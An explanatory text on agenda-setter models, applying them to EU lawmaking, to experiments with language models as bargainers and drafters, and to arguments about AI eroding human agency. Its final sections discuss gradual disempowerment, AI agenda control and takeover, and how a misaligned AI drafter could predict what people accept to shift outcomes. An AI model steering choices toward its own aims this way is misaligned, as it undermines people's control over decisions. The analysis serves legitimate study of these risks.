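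The figure of 60 assumes that a failed vote ends the matter. Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, point out that the government whose vote the Commission needs will also consider what the Council could agree on unanimously. All seven governments prefer a law at, say, 15 to no law. If the government at 30 expects that refusing 60 would lead the Council to amend the proposal to 15, it will accept at most 45. The Commission would also prefer 15 to no law, so it cannot credibly threaten to block the amendment.

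A worse status quo helps the agenda setter, so the Commission has the most to gain on subjects with no EU law yet. Once a law is at 60, the monopoly protects it, because five governments would vote for a cut to 50 but none of them can propose the cut.

According to the Court of Justice's 2015 judgment, the Commission decides whether to make a proposal unless EU law specifically obliges it to. This contradicts Tsebelis and Garrett, who deny that the Commission has this gatekeeping power and argue that it must make a proposal when the Council or Parliament asks.

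### Withdrawing a proposal

The unanimity rule doesn't help the Commission if all the governments want the same amendment. The Commission's remaining defence is to withdraw the proposal, as it did in the dispute that led to the 2015 judgment.

In 2011 the Commission proposed a general law on emergency loans and grants to non-EU countries with balance-of-payments problems. Parliament and the Council had been approving each package separately, which took months. The Commission wanted to approve the packages itself, under conditions set by the new law. By April 2013 Parliament and the Council had agreed in principle to keep approving each package themselves. The Commission withdrew the proposal two weeks later, and the Council, supported by ten governments, asked the court to annul the withdrawal.

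The treaties don't expressly give the Commission a right to withdraw proposals, as Poptcheva (2015) noted for Parliament's research service. But the court ruled for the Commission, holding that the right to withdraw a proposal was inseparable from the right to make one, as long as the Council had not yet acted. It added that withdrawal must not become a veto. The Commission may withdraw a proposal if an amendment would defeat its purpose. In this case the purpose was to speed up decisions, and the amendment would have kept the slow procedure. Before withdrawing a proposal, the Commission must take the other institutions' concerns into account. It must also give its reasons, and support them with convincing evidence if someone challenges them.

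How much this restricts the Commission is debatable. Ankersmit (2015), in *Curtailing the Commission’s right to withdraw*, stressed that the other institutions could now challenge a withdrawal on substance as well as procedure. Peers (2015) thought the procedural test very easy to pass, since the Commission only has to announce its intentions at a negotiating meeting or to a Council working party. The test of substance matters more, because a Commission that only wanted a stricter law would have a weak case for withdrawal if the amended version still served the original purpose.

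### Parliament as a conditional agenda setter

Until 1987, Parliament could do little more than give its opinion on a proposal. It gained some power to delay in 1980, when the court annulled a Council act because the Council hadn't properly consulted Parliament. Parliament then rewrote its rules so that it could postpone its final vote if the Commission ignored its amendments.

The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, gave Parliament a larger role through the *cooperation procedure*, which applied to most laws on the single market. After the Council adopted a position, Parliament could amend it by an absolute majority of its members. If the Commission backed an amendment, the Council could accept it by qualified majority but change it only by unanimity. In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, Tsebelis (1994) argued that Parliament could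 therefore offer the Council amendments that were easier to accept than to modify. This power was conditional because it required the Commission's support.

Suppose the Commission has proposed 45 to the seven governments and the Council has agreed. Parliament and the Commission both want 100. Parliament amends 45 to 60, and the Commission backs the change. If the Council does nothing, the law fails and the status quo of 0 remains, so the government at 30 accepts 60. The governments at 60 and 70 will not help the others lower it.

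But a Commission that wanted 100 should have proposed 60 itself. If it wanted only 45, it would refuse to back Parliament's increase. Either way, Parliament does not change the outcome when everyone knows what everyone else will accept. Moser (1996) objected in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* that Tsebelis had either left out part of the procedure or misdescribed its rules. Crombez (1996) modelled the same procedures in *Legislative Procedures in the European Community*. According to Tsebelis and Garrett, both critics concluded that the Commission had as much influence under cooperation as before.

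Tsebelis replied in *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (1996) that Moser's results depended on assuming a single dimension of policy and complete information. The example supports his point about information. Suppose the Commission proposed 45 because it mistakenly thought the fifth government's ideal point was 22.5. If the Commission learns during the negotiations that the ideal point is really 30, Parliament's amendment gives it a second chance to get 60.

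A dispute over exhaust limits for small cars shows how the procedure worked. As Rasmussen describes it, Parliament wanted stricter limits than the Commission had proposed in February 1988. The Commission rejected Parliament's amendments, and the Council adopted the weaker limits. Parliament's environment committee then threatened to reject the whole law, a rejection the Council could have overridden only by unanimous vote. The Commission gave way and put the amendments into a revised proposal. The Council also needed unanimity to weaken this new text, and there was little chance of that because at least three governments (Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands) were threatening to impose stricter limits on their own. The Council accepted the text by qualified majority.

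The last step is what Tsebelis's theory predicts. But Parliament got the Commission's backing by threatening a veto, so its success didn't come only from its power to amend. The three governments may also have made the threat more believable, because drivers in their countries would have faced stricter limits even if the law had failed.

Parliament was usually less successful. Under the cooperation procedure, the Commission accepted 54 percent of Parliament's amendments at the first reading and 43 percent at the second, according to parliamentary figures that Rasmussen cites. The Council accepted 41 and 21 percent. At least half of the second-reading amendments that had the Commission's support must therefore have failed in the Council. In these figures, a minor change of wording counts the same as a major change of policy.

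### From cooperation to codecision

The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, introduced the *codecision procedure*, which gave Parliament a full veto over the laws it covered. If conciliation failed, the Council could return to its own position, which became law unless an absolute majority of Parliament's members rejected it.

Tsebelis and Garrett argued that, contrary to what most observers thought, Parliament had often lost power under the Maastricht rules, because it had traded a right to propose for a right to veto. In the example, a Parliament that wants 100 could get 60 under the cooperation procedure if the Commission backed it. Under the Maastricht rules, the Council makes the last offer. If five governments settle on 40, Parliament accepts 40 because the only alternative is no law.

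To test this claim, Tsebelis and several colleagues examined more than 5,000 amendments from 1989 to 1994. Parliament's overall success rate was higher under codecision than under cooperation, but among amendments that the Commission had accepted, the rate was the same under both procedures. Tsebelis and Garrett acknowledge that this leaves their claim untested, because the comparison includes cases in which the governments were unanimous and Parliament had no agenda power to lose.

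The Amsterdam Treaty of 1999 abolished the Council's right to make Parliament a last offer when the conciliation committee fails to agree on a text. Without an agreement, there is now no law. Hix (2002), in *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation*, argues that governments gave this power away because the Maastricht rules were incomplete. Parliament could interpret them in its own favour and threaten not to cooperate unless the governments accepted its interpretation. A Parliament that cares about future laws can have good reason to reject a law it finds acceptable, much like the presidents who veto bills to build a reputation.

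The reform also weakened the Commission. It takes part in conciliation as a mediator, but it can't block a joint text. The text needs a qualified majority in the Council and a majority of the votes cast in Parliament, according to EU Monitor's *Conciliation Committee*. Neither institution can amend it, as with a conference committee's compromise in the US Congress, and König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) see the committee as an agenda setter. In the example, a Parliament that wants 100 would push for 60, the most that five governments will accept, while the government at 30 would hold out for 30. Tsebelis and Garrett expect such bargaining to end roughly midway between these positions, which would be about 45 whether the Commission had proposed 35 or 60.

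The record of Parliament's amendments also suggests that the Commission lost influence. The Commission's opinion on an amendment prevailed 85 percent of the time under cooperation and 70 percent under the Maastricht version of codecision. The change of procedure may not explain the whole drop, because the Commission's success rate was rising under cooperation and falling under codecision.

The Commission may have regained some influence in carrying out laws. Tsebelis and Garrett argue that it has more freedom to interpret a law when legislators find it hard to pass a new one, and under codecision both Parliament and the Council must agree to any correction. If the Commission can also refuse to propose the correction, it has more freedom than Tsebelis and Garrett suggest.

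### Who sets the agenda in practice

The Commission writes the proposals, but the ideas often come from elsewhere. Kreppel found in *The Limitations of the Inside Track* that only 40 percent of the laws the EU adopted over a decade came from the Commission's own stated priorities. Governments or Parliament had not necessarily demanded the other 60 percent, which could include routine updates to older laws. Still, the figure suggests that the Commission does not use its monopoly mainly to pursue its own programme.

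Kreppel and Oztas (2017), in *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune*, distinguish technical from political agenda setting. A technical agenda setter drafts the proposals but has little influence over policy, because others make the decisions. In the 1978 model, the player who drafts the proposal is always a political agenda setter too. The Commission is only a technical one if it feels unable to refuse a request for a proposal, or if others can easily rewrite its text.

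A high success rate wouldn't show whether the Commission is powerful. A Commission that wants 100 but proposes and gets 60 has used its position to move policy, while one that wants 40 when governments already favour about 40 may simply be lucky. Both would pass everything they proposed. To distinguish power from luck, Oztas and Kreppel (2022) compared the Commission's annual work programmes with the priorities of other institutions in *Power or Luck*, including the conclusions of the European Council, where the national leaders meet. They conclude that the Commission's independent influence on policy is limited.

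Much of the literature asks whether the European Council, where the national leaders meet, has displaced the Commission as the EU's main agenda setter. Bocquillon and Kassim, in *Setting the EU's agenda in time of crises*, argue that this debate misunderstands how the two deal with each other. If the leaders asked for "action on energy prices", for example, the Commission would still have a great deal to decide when it drafted the law.

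Another approach is to measure how much a proposal changes before it becomes law. *One agenda-setter or many* (Rauh 2021) compares 2,237 Commission proposals from 1994 to 2016 with the resulting laws by measuring how much editing is needed to turn one text into the other. Proposals were more likely to survive unchanged if Parliament was less involved, which fits the argument that codecision weakened the Commission. They were also more likely to survive if they were simple, the department that drafted them had more experience, and the Commission's departments had coordinated well. Rauh concludes that departments differ in how well they foresee what will pass.

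An unchanged text doesn't prove that the Commission had influence either. In the seven-government example, an ambitious proposal of 60 and a cautious one of 40 would both pass without edits. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how much the edits matter, because replacing 60 with 40 changes only one number in the text.

Governments can limit the Commission's power before it proposes any laws, because they and Parliament choose its members. Crombez, Huysmans and Van Gestel model this choice in *Choosing an influential agenda setter*, assuming that governments and Parliament both look ahead to the laws each possible Commission would produce. If the governments in the example expect a Commission at 100 to get a law at 60, those at 10 to 40 have a strong reason to prefer a Commission at 40, which would propose a law at 40. But Parliament has to approve the choice and may want the more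 ambitious candidate.

### Parliament's campaign for a right to propose

In June 2022 the European Parliament voted by 420 to 117, with 35 abstentions, to demand its own right to propose laws, at least on subjects where it already decides jointly with the Council. Agence Europe's *MEPs call for direct right of legislative initiative* noted that this would require reforming the EU's institutions. In 2023 Parliament called for a convention to amend the treaties.

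Meanwhile, Parliament negotiated for more influence under the existing treaties. In September 2025 it reached a provisional deal with the Commission to replace their 2010 agreement on how they work together. Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*. The presidents of the two institutions signed it in April.

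The agreement strengthens the Commission's follow-up to Parliament's requests for new laws. Parliament may also ask the Commission to revise or repeal existing laws, which Wahl, in *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement*, calls a "negative right of initiative". The Brussels Times' *EU institutions revise 13-year-old pact to deepen collaboration in crises, laws* reported that the Commission would continue to follow up on Parliament's initiatives while applying principles such as proportionality, which still leaves it room to decline these requests.

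In talks between December 2025 and February 2026, EU governments raised concerns even about the promised follow-up to Parliament's requests for legislation, and insisted on keeping the balance of powers set by the treaties, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. If the Commission routinely turned those requests into proposals, Parliament would gain much of the right to propose laws even though the treaties had not changed.

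The value of that right would depend on whether Parliament and the Commission disagree. If both want 100, Parliament would propose the same 60 as the Commission. But suppose the law already stands at 60 and a newly elected Parliament wants 20. The governments at 10 to 50 would accept a cut to 40, so Parliament would get 40 if it could make its own proposal. Under the 2026 agreement, it can ask for a cut, but a Commission that prefers 60 can refuse. Removing the Commission's power to refuse would require a treaty change, which any one of the EU's 27 governments can block.

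## Experiments with AI systems in bargaining and drafting

The European Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but only the Commission can make one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) put a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in Parliament's position. Language models also played every other role.

### A request that never reached the vote

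Three representatives, all played by the model Qwen3-Next-80B, each have instructions to get the best payoff for their own group. One of them, the requester, publicly names the plan it wants. The setter then puts one of four plans to a vote. If any of the three votes no, every group gets its fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Setter's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
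|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's choice | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The setter's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requester voted no, and everyone got the fallback. A setter in the 1978 model would have foreseen this and offered the other compromise, which gives its group 57 points instead of the fallback's 41. Offering the 77-point plan makes sense only if it has more than a 44 percent chance of passing.

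Ali ran 60 games of this kind. In all of them, the requester stood to lose from the setter's favourite plan and asked for one that would benefit everyone. The setter offered such a plan in 6 games. In the other 54 it offered the plan that benefited its own group most, and the requester vetoed it.

In each game, a second copy of the setter received the same payoffs, request and reminder that it needed three yes votes, along with a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 without the counts to 31 with them. In 26 games only the setter with the counts reached such an agreement, and in one game only the setter without them did.

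The setter could have worked out everything in the counts from the payoffs. School officials lose referendums partly because they don't know what voters want, but this setter had all the information it needed and still made offers that were bound to fail. Even 31 agreements is a modest result, because two of the four plans benefited everyone. A setter choosing at random would have offered one of those two about half the time, and a setter that always passed the request along would have offered one every time.

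It is also unclear whether the counts helped the setter predict the votes or whether it just picked a plan marked "3". Of its 31 successful offers, 17 were the requester's choice and 14 were the compromise that gave the setter more. A setter that predicted the votes and sought only its own group's gain would have offered the compromise every time.

Across both versions, the requester vetoed all 83 offers that would have hurt its group, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. Ali had made voting easy by showing each voter its own payoff under the offer next to its fallback, and had used the model only after it passed a test that included rejecting losing offers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether language models can recognise a harmful proposal that is harder to read. It does show the limit of a veto, since the requester in the example kept its 42 points but had no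 way to put the 58-point plan to a vote.

An earlier study by Ali compared voting rules, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 playing all three roles. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans benefited everyone. The setter made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the setter then made a final offer. Each game had two endings under each rule, one in which the players saw only which plans the others had named and one in which they also saw the accompanying messages.

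| Rule | Final votes | Plans passed at one group's expense | Plans passed that helped everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 24 | 0 | 2 |

Under majority rule, the setter needed only one partner and could ignore the third group, as in the Baron–Ferejohn model. Unanimity stopped this, but 22 of the 24 votes ended in the fallback. The other two players were also an obstacle, because in their counteroffers they never named the plan that helped everyone. Across all 18 games in the study, including six without a conflict, unanimity raised the payoff of the worst-off group by about 5 points on a scale of 100.

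### What AI proposers offer

Some AI proposers ask for too little, unlike Ali's setters, who asked for too much. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig had language models play the ultimatum game as proposers and responders, and varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some models came close to maximising their profit and others chose much as people do, but some offered the responder more than half. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, and an even larger share when the responder was human.

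The models' reasoning linked these offers to the risk of refusal, not to generosity. Human responders rarely refuse an equal split, so this would be a poor calculation against them.

An AI system's instructions also affect how it bargains. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 games in which language models played both sides and had up to five rounds to divide $10. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair players always agreed, and two greedy ones agreed in about 94 percent of games. The players almost always chose strategies that matched their instructions. There is therefore no typical AI offer to put into the setter model, and a company that deploys an AI proposer decides much of what the proposer will ask for.

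A cautious proposer may earn at least as much as a person would. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. On each turn one player proposed a trade, which failed only if both others refused, so neither could veto it alone. Each group consisted entirely of people (216 in total), of language models released in 2024, or of specialised programs that calculated which trades others were likely to accept.

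The programs' aggressive proposals often failed, but their groups still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible gain. In the medium-difficulty game, groups of GPT-4o achieved 62 percent with modest proposals that usually passed, and groups of people achieved 59 percent. Each player had three turns to propose, so a refusal hurt a proposer less than it would hurt a setter who could make only one offer. Because Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, these totals don't show how much a modest AI proposer would lose to a tougher opponent.

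### How people respond to an offer from an AI

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka bargain live over 100 points, either with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. Each round of delay reduces the first player's payoff to 60 percent of its value and the second player's to 40 percent.

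If both players care only about money, the first player can take nearly everything in the last round. In the second round, that is worth 60 points to the first player, so the second player has to offer 60 and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player in the first round, so the first player should open by offering 16.

GPT-5.4 was far more generous than that. It offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People responded to opening offers below 50 as follows:

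| Who made the offer | Number of offers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 102 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 129 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, when its earnings could go to another participant | 126 | 97.6% |

A person who refused could make a counteroffer, so this was not a pure veto. But refusing 40 points could never earn them more money, because even the full 100 in the next round would be worth only 40. About one in seven of the answers people gave to GPT-5.4 was therefore a costly refusal of the kind seen in the ultimatum game. A dislike of inequality doesn't easily explain these refusals, since nobody received the AI's points. When another participant might receive them, refusals nearly disappeared.

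People also offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, an average of 38.2 points compared with 41.7. It accepted most of these offers, and people who moved first earned about 56 points against it and 51 against another person. The proposer's advantage was therefore somewhat larger when the responder was an AI, but GPT-5.4 still rejected some offers worth more to it than its own counteroffers would have been.

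*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which used decisions collected beforehand from an early version of ChatGPT. The AI decided on behalf of a participant, who received the money. In the ultimatum game, people required slightly more from ChatGPT (at least 4.17 out of 10) than from a person (4.12). As proposers, they offered 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when a person would. When they didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people.

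The evidence is mixed on whether people bargain with AI as they do with humans, as Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) note in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated algorithmic and human opponents alike. A 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, described by Fu and colleagues, found that people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. TechRound reports the opposite finding from University College Dublin, where people were more willing to accept an offer of $0.10 if they thought it came from an AI.

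The differences Fu and Dvorak measured are small compared with the effect of offer size in ordinary ultimatum games. An AI that proposes an unequal division should therefore meet roughly as much resistance as a person making the same proposal.

### Is it right to refuse an AI?

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each offer from 0 to 10, out of a total of 10. The offers were hypothetical and came from either a person or a language model acting on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

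Overall, participants rated it more appropriate to refuse an offer from the language model than one from a person, but the difference came from generous offers. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated refusing an offer of 6 or more as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate if it came from the model. For offers of 3 or less there was no clear difference, so people don't seem to think a low offer deserves refusal more when it comes from an AI.

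Participants judged more harshly when the recipient could not refuse. People in a separate British sample rated almost every division that gave the recipient half or less as less appropriate when a language model imposed it than when a person did.

Niszczota and Antoniou also found no clear objection to a language model that refuses offers on someone's behalf. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used a mathematical model to study the possible effects of such refusals. In the model, proposers offer either 50 or 10 percent, and simulated humans tend to copy whoever earns more. Offering 10 percent earns a proposer less on average than offering half if fewer than five-ninths of responders accept it, so AI responders that always refuse it can push proposers towards equal offers. AI proposers that always offer half don't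 make low offers less profitable for other proposers, and they give human responders no reason to become stricter.

In a simulation with 100 humans in each role who nearly always copied higher earners, about 58 strict AI responders were enough to make equal offers the norm. AI proposers alone did not have this effect. The result depends on how the simulated humans learn.

### When the AI is only a label

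Real AI players may bargain differently from people, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the AI's identity or its conduct. To separate the two, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited 2,234 human participants and labelled each opponent on screen as "Human" or "AI". Players couldn't see their own label.

Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Anyone could propose a division, and any two players could agree on one without the third. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round on average, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled as human.

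| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The smaller payoffs in the second row account for 71 percent of the gap, and exclusion for the rest. The bias was already present in the opening offers, where a player labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

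This is good evidence about attitudes, because the labels were assigned at random and the rules were the same for everyone. It isn't evidence about how AI systems bargain, since a real AI might demand more than these players did, or accept less. The experiment also gave no one a veto. A player with a veto can't be left out of an agreement, which would remove one source of the gap. Players labelled as AI also got less in agreements that all three accepted, but even then the others could have gone ahead without them.

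Telling some participants that the AI players were acting for a human made little difference to the gap. Fu and colleagues found something similar with a real AI. The chance that another participant would receive the AI's earnings made people more willing to accept its offers but didn't clearly raise their own offers.

### AI systems that write the draft

The proposers so far chose an amount or picked from a short list, but a drafter can also choose the wording. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called the Policy Writer, which drafts a group's policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. Participants can argue for changes, but the Policy Writer produces the final text.

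Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and the draft was an ordinary written statement. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. A general statement can satisfy people who want different things, so easy acceptance of a draft may be weak evidence that it settles anything. Anthis and colleagues then switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another.

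An agent's influence score measures how close the final budget is to the one its simulated person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points. If the person wants to divide a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the final draft gives each 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

In almost 6,000 of these discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific percentages also helped, and honest figures worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, so whoever sets the speaking order has some control over the draft.

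Anthis and colleagues then had 746 people try three ways of producing a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, the Policy Writer, a single AI drafter, interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the Policy Writer least. Having an agent speak for them closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the Policy Writer and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

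People's views on the budget also changed during all three processes, and they changed more when people joined the discussion than when an agent spoke for them. Those who joined saw the drafts and also heard the other agents' arguments, so the change can't be attributed to the drafts alone.

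## What the models predict if AI systems draft every option

The Policy Writer drafted budgets for people in an experiment. If AI systems drafted most of the laws, budgets and plans that people decide on, people could lose influence over the results even if they kept every vote they have now. In a Pew Research Center canvass of experts, Stephen Downes predicted that people would have too little control over the choices available to them. Researchers have since developed this worry in a formal model, a historical comparison and an argument about incentives.

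### Three versions of the argument

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end that power. In a committee of three that votes by majority, every pair is a minimal decisive coalition.

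They describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective power:

- **Disenfranchisement** takes people out of the decision. If two of the three members drop out, the third decides alone.
- **AI enfranchisement** gives AI systems a say. If two AI members join the committee, a majority is three out of five, and nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI.
- **AI agenda control** leaves the votes as they are but lets AI systems shape which alternatives reach the voters. Any pair can still decide, but only among the options it receives.

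Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Having a single minimal coalition doesn't by itself imply control by AI, because a human committee that requires unanimity also has only one, the whole committee. The most important thing to track is therefore who belongs to the coalition. Counting voters would also miss agenda control unless the drafter was counted too.

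The model shows how to measure a loss of influence but doesn't show that one is happening. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux said that work on "agency audits" of new AI models was still under way. He suggested watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, but the setter model implies that the override rate is hard to interpret. A setter who knows what people will accept is never refused, whether it shares their aims or takes the whole surplus, and people who have stopped checking don't refuse either.

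*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI drafting with the work of ministers in imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne. No emperor could answer every provincial report himself, so secretaries read the reports and attached slips with draft replies. The emperor could approve a draft with his vermilion brush or write something else. The official Ming history records that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Niu concludes that the secretaries controlled the decisions, because approving a draft took far less effort than replacing it.

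The record of approvals is weak evidence that the secretaries got their own way, because secretaries who wrote exactly what the emperor wanted would have had the same record. Better evidence would come from cases in which the emperor and his secretaries wanted different things.

Niu also ran a statistical test on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, but it concerns publicity about AI failures, not drafting. As a country's online government services improved, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there. The estimate is imprecise, and Niu accepts that the data can't rule out that better administrations simply have fewer failures. The claim about drafting therefore rests on the historical analogy.

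Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. States have reason to look after citizens whose labour they need, and that reason weakens if AI does the work. Politicians might still formally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to word them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. These arguments are about what could happen and don't measure how much influence people have lost.

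The setter model can predict how far an AI drafter would move outcomes under given conditions. The predictions and numerical examples below apply that model and its successors to AI. Moon and Boudreaux, Niu, and Kulveit and colleagues did not make these predictions, which are only as reliable as the models' assumptions.

### Whose aims the draft reflects

An AI-written draft can reflect the aims of the person who asked for it, the company that built the system, or the system itself. Suppose a veto holder's ideal point is 50. If she instructs the system and it does as she asks, it drafts 50 and she loses nothing. If a school board whose ideal point is 90 instructs it instead, the board is the setter, just as it would be if it had written the draft itself.

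An AI system that drafts what it is told to is not an independent agenda setter, just as the European Commission is only a technical agenda setter when it writes what others request. Much current use fits this description. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff in the US House of Representatives and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. They presumably decide what the bills are for.

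But instructions rarely cover everything. Someone who requests a bill on school meals might specify the cost and leave eligibility, deadlines and enforcement to the system. Those provisions then depend partly on how the developer trained the system and on standing instructions that the user may never see. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents draft proposals on behalf of the people they represent. When agents were instructed to start from their own person's viewpoint and avoid "bland common ground", the proposals became two to three times more diverse. Whoever writes such instructions therefore has some control over which options are proposed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that people need the power to define a system's goals as well as to reject or alter what it produces.

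The AI system is itself the agenda setter only if it is *misaligned* (it has aims its developers and users didn't intend) and those aims affect its drafts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of the paper's scenario involve either misalignment or power concentrated among a few people. If alignment is solved, the notes put the chance that all humans lose power at about a tenth of the chance of either of those outcomes. That is a guess, but it suggests that the people who control the AI systems deserve at least as much attention as the systems.

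### What refusal leaves people with

Suppose the veto holder's ideal point is 50, the drafter's is 90, and people who refuse the draft can still write their own plan at 40. The drafter then proposes 60, which is 10 points from the veto holder's ideal. If people come to depend on AI and lose the ability to write good plans, refusal might leave them with 10, and the drafter could then get 90. The veto holder's loss would rise from 10 points to 40, even though she never accepts anything worse than what refusal would bring. Boudreaux similarly argues, without the numbers, that each decision to delegate may be sensible, while thousands of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding. He also expects the change to be hard to reverse, because people would lack the skills to take over and removing the systems would be costly.

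A veto holder who looks ahead can limit this. Suppose that accepting the draft this year would lower next year's fallback from 40 to 35. Next year's proposal would then be 65 instead of 60, so she should accept nothing above 55 this year. The drafter prefers 55 to a refusal, so it offers 55, which compensates her in advance for becoming dependent. But she can protect herself this way only if she decides alone. If thousands of officials use the drafts, one who turns down a convenient draft does almost nothing to preserve everyone's skills, so each may accept 60 now, and all of them face 65 next year.

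Dependence also matters less where refusal leaves an existing law in force. A law at 50 stays at 50 even if nobody remembers how to write laws, as long as somebody can still administer it. Dependence matters more for annual budgets, emergency plans and anything else that people have to write afresh.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise to restore human decision-making and test whether they could do it. In the setter model, this protects the fallback, much as Oregon's safety net did for school budgets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test to separate delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic means of regaining their influence.

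### Predicting what people will accept

A veto holder gains when the setter doesn't know her ideal point and has to guess it. An AI drafter with records of her past decisions might guess well. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates how likely a person is to accept advice that contradicts their own judgment, given how confident the person and the adviser are. It uses the estimate to decide when advice is worth giving. A self-interested setter could use a similar estimate to work out how far it can shift a proposal in its own favor before the veto holder rejects it.

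Even a rough prediction helps the setter. In the earlier case, the status quo is 0, the setter wants 1, the veto holder's ideal point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and losses are quadratic. Suppose the drafter can tell only whether that ideal point is above or below 0.5. It offers 1 if the point is above 0.5 and about 0.42 if it is below.

| What the drafter knows | Drafter's expected loss | Veto holder's expected loss | Chance of a veto |
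|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 0.41 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Which half she is in | 0.31 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Her exact ideal point | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |

Better prediction roughly doubles the veto holder's average loss, but it also prevents failed proposals and benefits veto holders who are close to the setter's ideal point.

AI drafters may or may not use such knowledge. The setters Ali tested often failed to use it, but that was a limitation of one model in one kind of game, so it is not a reliable protection.

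The threat to secrecy is greater if one company supplies both the system that drafts the options and the assistant that people use to think over their answer. A person might tell the assistant the worst terms they would accept, which is the information a bargainer most needs to hide. Keeping the two systems' data separate would restore some of the secrecy.

### Rival drafters

Like other proposers, rival AI drafters help a veto holder much more if they favor different outcomes, so the number of products on the market is a poor measure of competition over the agenda. Ten drafting tools built on the same underlying model might all leave out the same options. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models may in effect come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*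 (2026), a study of 272 experts, imagined people delegating to the same tools from two companies, giving the companies' owners more influence.

One could test for this by giving several systems the same brief and comparing their drafts. Similar drafts might just mean that the question has one good answer, so the test would work best on questions where informed people disagree. Even if the drafts vary, a single system still controls the agenda if it chooses which drafts people see.

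### Writing, amending and checking

People today can rewrite an AI's draft, but doing so takes effort. The more effort it takes, the further the AI can move the outcome from what people want, as with the right of initiative discussed earlier.

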